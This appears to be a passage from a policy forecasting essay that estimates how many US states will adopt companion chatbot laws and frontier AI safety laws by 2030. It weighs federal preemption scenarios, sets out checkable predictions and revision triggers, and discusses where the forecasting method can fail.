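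Chatbot laws regulate few companies, and some of those companies help write them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that tech companies have had heavy input into many state bills, and that some of those enacted exempt most of the popular chatbots. Such exemptions make a law easier to pass but less likely to change anything, so a forecast that only counts laws will miss how little some of them may change.

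Other pressures should slow adoption. The most eager states have probably acted already, and companies that supported the 2026 bills may fight new ones that copy New York's stricter October law. A reasonable guess, between a constant rate and the collapse described in the bulletin, is that the adoption rate will fall by a fifth each year, from 21% in 2026 to 17% in 2027 and 9% in 2030. That would bring the total to 18 states at the end of 2027, 23 at the end of 2028 and 28 at the end of 2030.

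Frontier laws are harder to project because only two states have adopted one since California. Between 3% and 4% of the remaining states adopted one each year, and that rate would give nine or ten states by the end of 2030. If only states that voted for Harris would consider one, the rate among them is about 9% and the total comes to eight. Frontier laws have company support, but they lack the grieving parents who helped chatbot bills pass. The estimate here is eight states if Congress does nothing.

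### Step 5: Add Congress

Congress could leave the states alone, set a floor, set a narrow ceiling that saves most state laws, or set a broad ceiling. The table gives the chance that each outcome is in place at the end of 2030, a plausible range for that chance, and the number of state laws expected in that case.

| Federal law at the end of 2030 | Chance | States with a chatbot law | States with a frontier law |
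|---|---|---|---|
| No general or frontier AI statute | 55% (45–65%) | 28 | 8 |
| Floor | 10% (5–15%) | 25 | 6 |
| Narrow ceiling on frontier safety, with savings clauses | 30% (20–40%) | 28 | 4, mostly unenforceable |
| Broad ceiling | 5% (2–10%) | 20, some partly unenforceable | 4, unenforceable |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 27 | 6 |

Congress has an estimated 45% chance of passing an AI statute by the end of 2030, or roughly one in four in each of the next two Congresses. It has gone 24 years without a general breach notice law and eight without a general privacy law, although companies have asked for both. An AI bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate and could be vetoed by the president. But the largest developers and members of both parties want a federal rule. Readers who think AI is much more urgent than privacy would have reason to raise the estimate.

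**Floor.** A federal floor now has Trahan's support but offers little to the companies or the White House, so its most likely path to passage is under a Democratic president in 2029 with a larger Senate majority. The estimates are slightly lower here because some states would then see less need for their own laws.

**Narrow ceiling.** The FRONTIER Act already offers a text, and its limits on states cover a subject on which few of them have legislated. Sponsors can also attach such a ceiling to something Congress wants to pass. The June 2026 draft that preceded the Act would have extended a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). But House Democrats rejected that draft's broader preemption within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer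 Protections for Three Years* (2026), so a ceiling's chance of passing depends on keeping it narrow. Chatbot laws would continue to spread, and perhaps one more state would pass a frontier law before the ceiling arrived.

A broad federal ceiling on state AI laws would need Republicans to regain Congress in 2028 or Democrats to accept it in exchange for strong federal duties. Both are possible but unlikely. Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that, after the 2025 moratorium failed, a new one would probably need to come with substantive federal rules to have a realistic chance of passing.

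A separate federal law on children and chatbots could also change the forecast. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced one such bill, the GUARD Act, in April 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. The House passed another, the KIDS Act, by August. Both expire with the old Congress in January, but their sponsors can reintroduce them. Such a law has an estimated 40% chance of passing by 2030, and an estimated 20% chance of both passing and stopping states from adding their own rules. If it stopped them at about 20 states, the average forecast would fall by one to two states, to about 26.

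The final estimate is that 26 states will have chatbot laws at the end of 2030, with an 80% chance that the number falls between 17 and 36. For frontier laws, the estimate is six states, with an 80% range of three to eleven.

### Subject, text and practice

Counts of laws measure only whether states are regulating the same subjects. The next table adds predictions about the text of those laws and about company practice, worded so that someone could check them at the end of 2030.

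| Kind of convergence | Prediction for the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | At least 26 states have a companion chatbot law | 50% |
| Subject | At least ten states have a frontier law on California's pattern | 20% |
| Text | At least 20 states define a chatbot, and list its duties to minors, in nearly the same words | 5% |
| Text | All state frontier laws still use the same computing and revenue thresholds | 30% |
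| Practice | Each of the largest developers publishes one safety framework for the whole country | 90% |
| Practice | The five most popular companion chatbot apps treat teenagers the same way in every state | 35% |

Text convergence has the lowest odds because privacy laws, which started from a shared pattern, are drifting apart. Nine states amended theirs in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Releases Updated Report on the State Comprehensive Privacy Law Landscape* (2025), and Jones reports that Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire amended theirs in 2026. Chatbot laws are drifting apart too. Idaho and Nebraska share a text, but New York and California have each gone beyond their first laws in different directions. Frontier laws start out more alike, and the main threat to that similarity is California's yearly review of whether its thresholds still make sense.

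Company practice could converge much further, as the ChoicePoint case shows. The company first notified about 35,000 Californians of a data breach, because only California required it to. After attorneys general elsewhere protested, it notified more than 100,000 people in other states. Today a company can meet most state breach deadlines by following the shortest one everywhere.

Developers have even more reason to publish a single safety framework. Chatbot companies face a harder choice over New York's ban on simulated emotion. Some will probably remove the feature only in New York, or block teenagers there.

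### Events that should change the forecast

| Date | Event | How to revise |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the frontier thresholds | If it recommends a lower one, cut the 30% chance of common thresholds to about 15% |
| January 12 to May 31, 2027 | Texas's regular session | A Texas chatbot law would justify a higher rate for Trump states; failure after a serious attempt would justify a lower one |
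| July 1, 2027 | Idaho's and Nebraska's chatbot laws take effect, and chatbot companies take on more duties in California | Compare the apps in these states with those in states that have no law, and revise the 35% |
| December 31, 2027 | First yearly count | See below |
| January 1, 2028 | Large frontier developers become subject to Illinois's audit rule | If other states copy the audit, raise the frontier estimate and lower the odds of common text |
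| January 2029 | New president and new Congress | Redo all four federal probabilities |

Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives the July date for California.

The number of new states in 2027 will be the most useful single figure. A constant rate would produce about eight, and a collapse like the bulletin's would produce two or three. The two assumptions are about equally likely to produce a number just under five, so five or more would favor the constant rate and four or fewer would favor the collapse. Six would fit the middle path almost exactly.

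A federal appeals court could at any time strike down the rules on what chatbots may say to minors as a violation of free speech. Legislators might then settle for requiring disclosure alone. The count might hardly fall, but the laws would require less.

### Where the method can fail

Ten adoptions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if each state decided independently and the true rate never changed, the 2026 result would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 12% to 34%, which would lead to between 27 and 43 states by the end of 2030. The real uncertainty is larger because states did not decide independently in 2026. Several worked from similar texts with the same company's support.

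The comparison cases are also biased toward laws that spread, since nearly half the states or more adopted each one. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act on high-risk AI should be included too. Chatbot laws have already passed the point where that act failed, but a new kind of AI law with one adopter has not, so the insurance model laws' 7% to 8% is a generous starting rate for it.

This method would have badly overestimated the spread of privacy laws. At the end of 2024, after two years in which about 17% of the remaining states passed a law each year, it would have predicted nearly ten new laws by the end of 2026, but states passed four. Legislators in at least 13 states proposed privacy laws in 2025, and all the bills failed, partly because of opposition from both ends of the political spectrum, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Stalled State Data Privacy Laws*. Counting bills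 would not have improved the forecast much. The *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* (2024) shows that states considered 59 bills in each of 2022 and 2023 but passed two in the first year and seven in the second.

Shocks can also push the other way, as the ChoicePoint data breach did. NPR found at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Levy reports. A shocking trial could lead a dozen legislatures to take up bills in a single spring, while a large settlement could persuade some of them that their existing consumer laws are enough.

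Finally, trackers can count the same laws differently. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states enacted chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, but it names eleven, and two of those, California and New York, first acted in 2025. Treating all twelve as new adopters would give a rate of 25% instead of 21%. The Future of Privacy Forum lists 15 states because it includes the 2025 laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. At the 2026 rate, starting from 15 states gives 37 by the end of 2030 instead of 35.

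Privacy laws still have the same problem after eight years. Jones counts 23 states, Byte Back (2026) counts 24, and 4As' *The 25-State Reality* (2026) counts 25. They differ partly over Florida, whose law covers only very large companies. A forecaster who switched from the lowest count to the highest from one year to the next would record two adoptions that never happened, equal to half the real number of adoptions in 2026.
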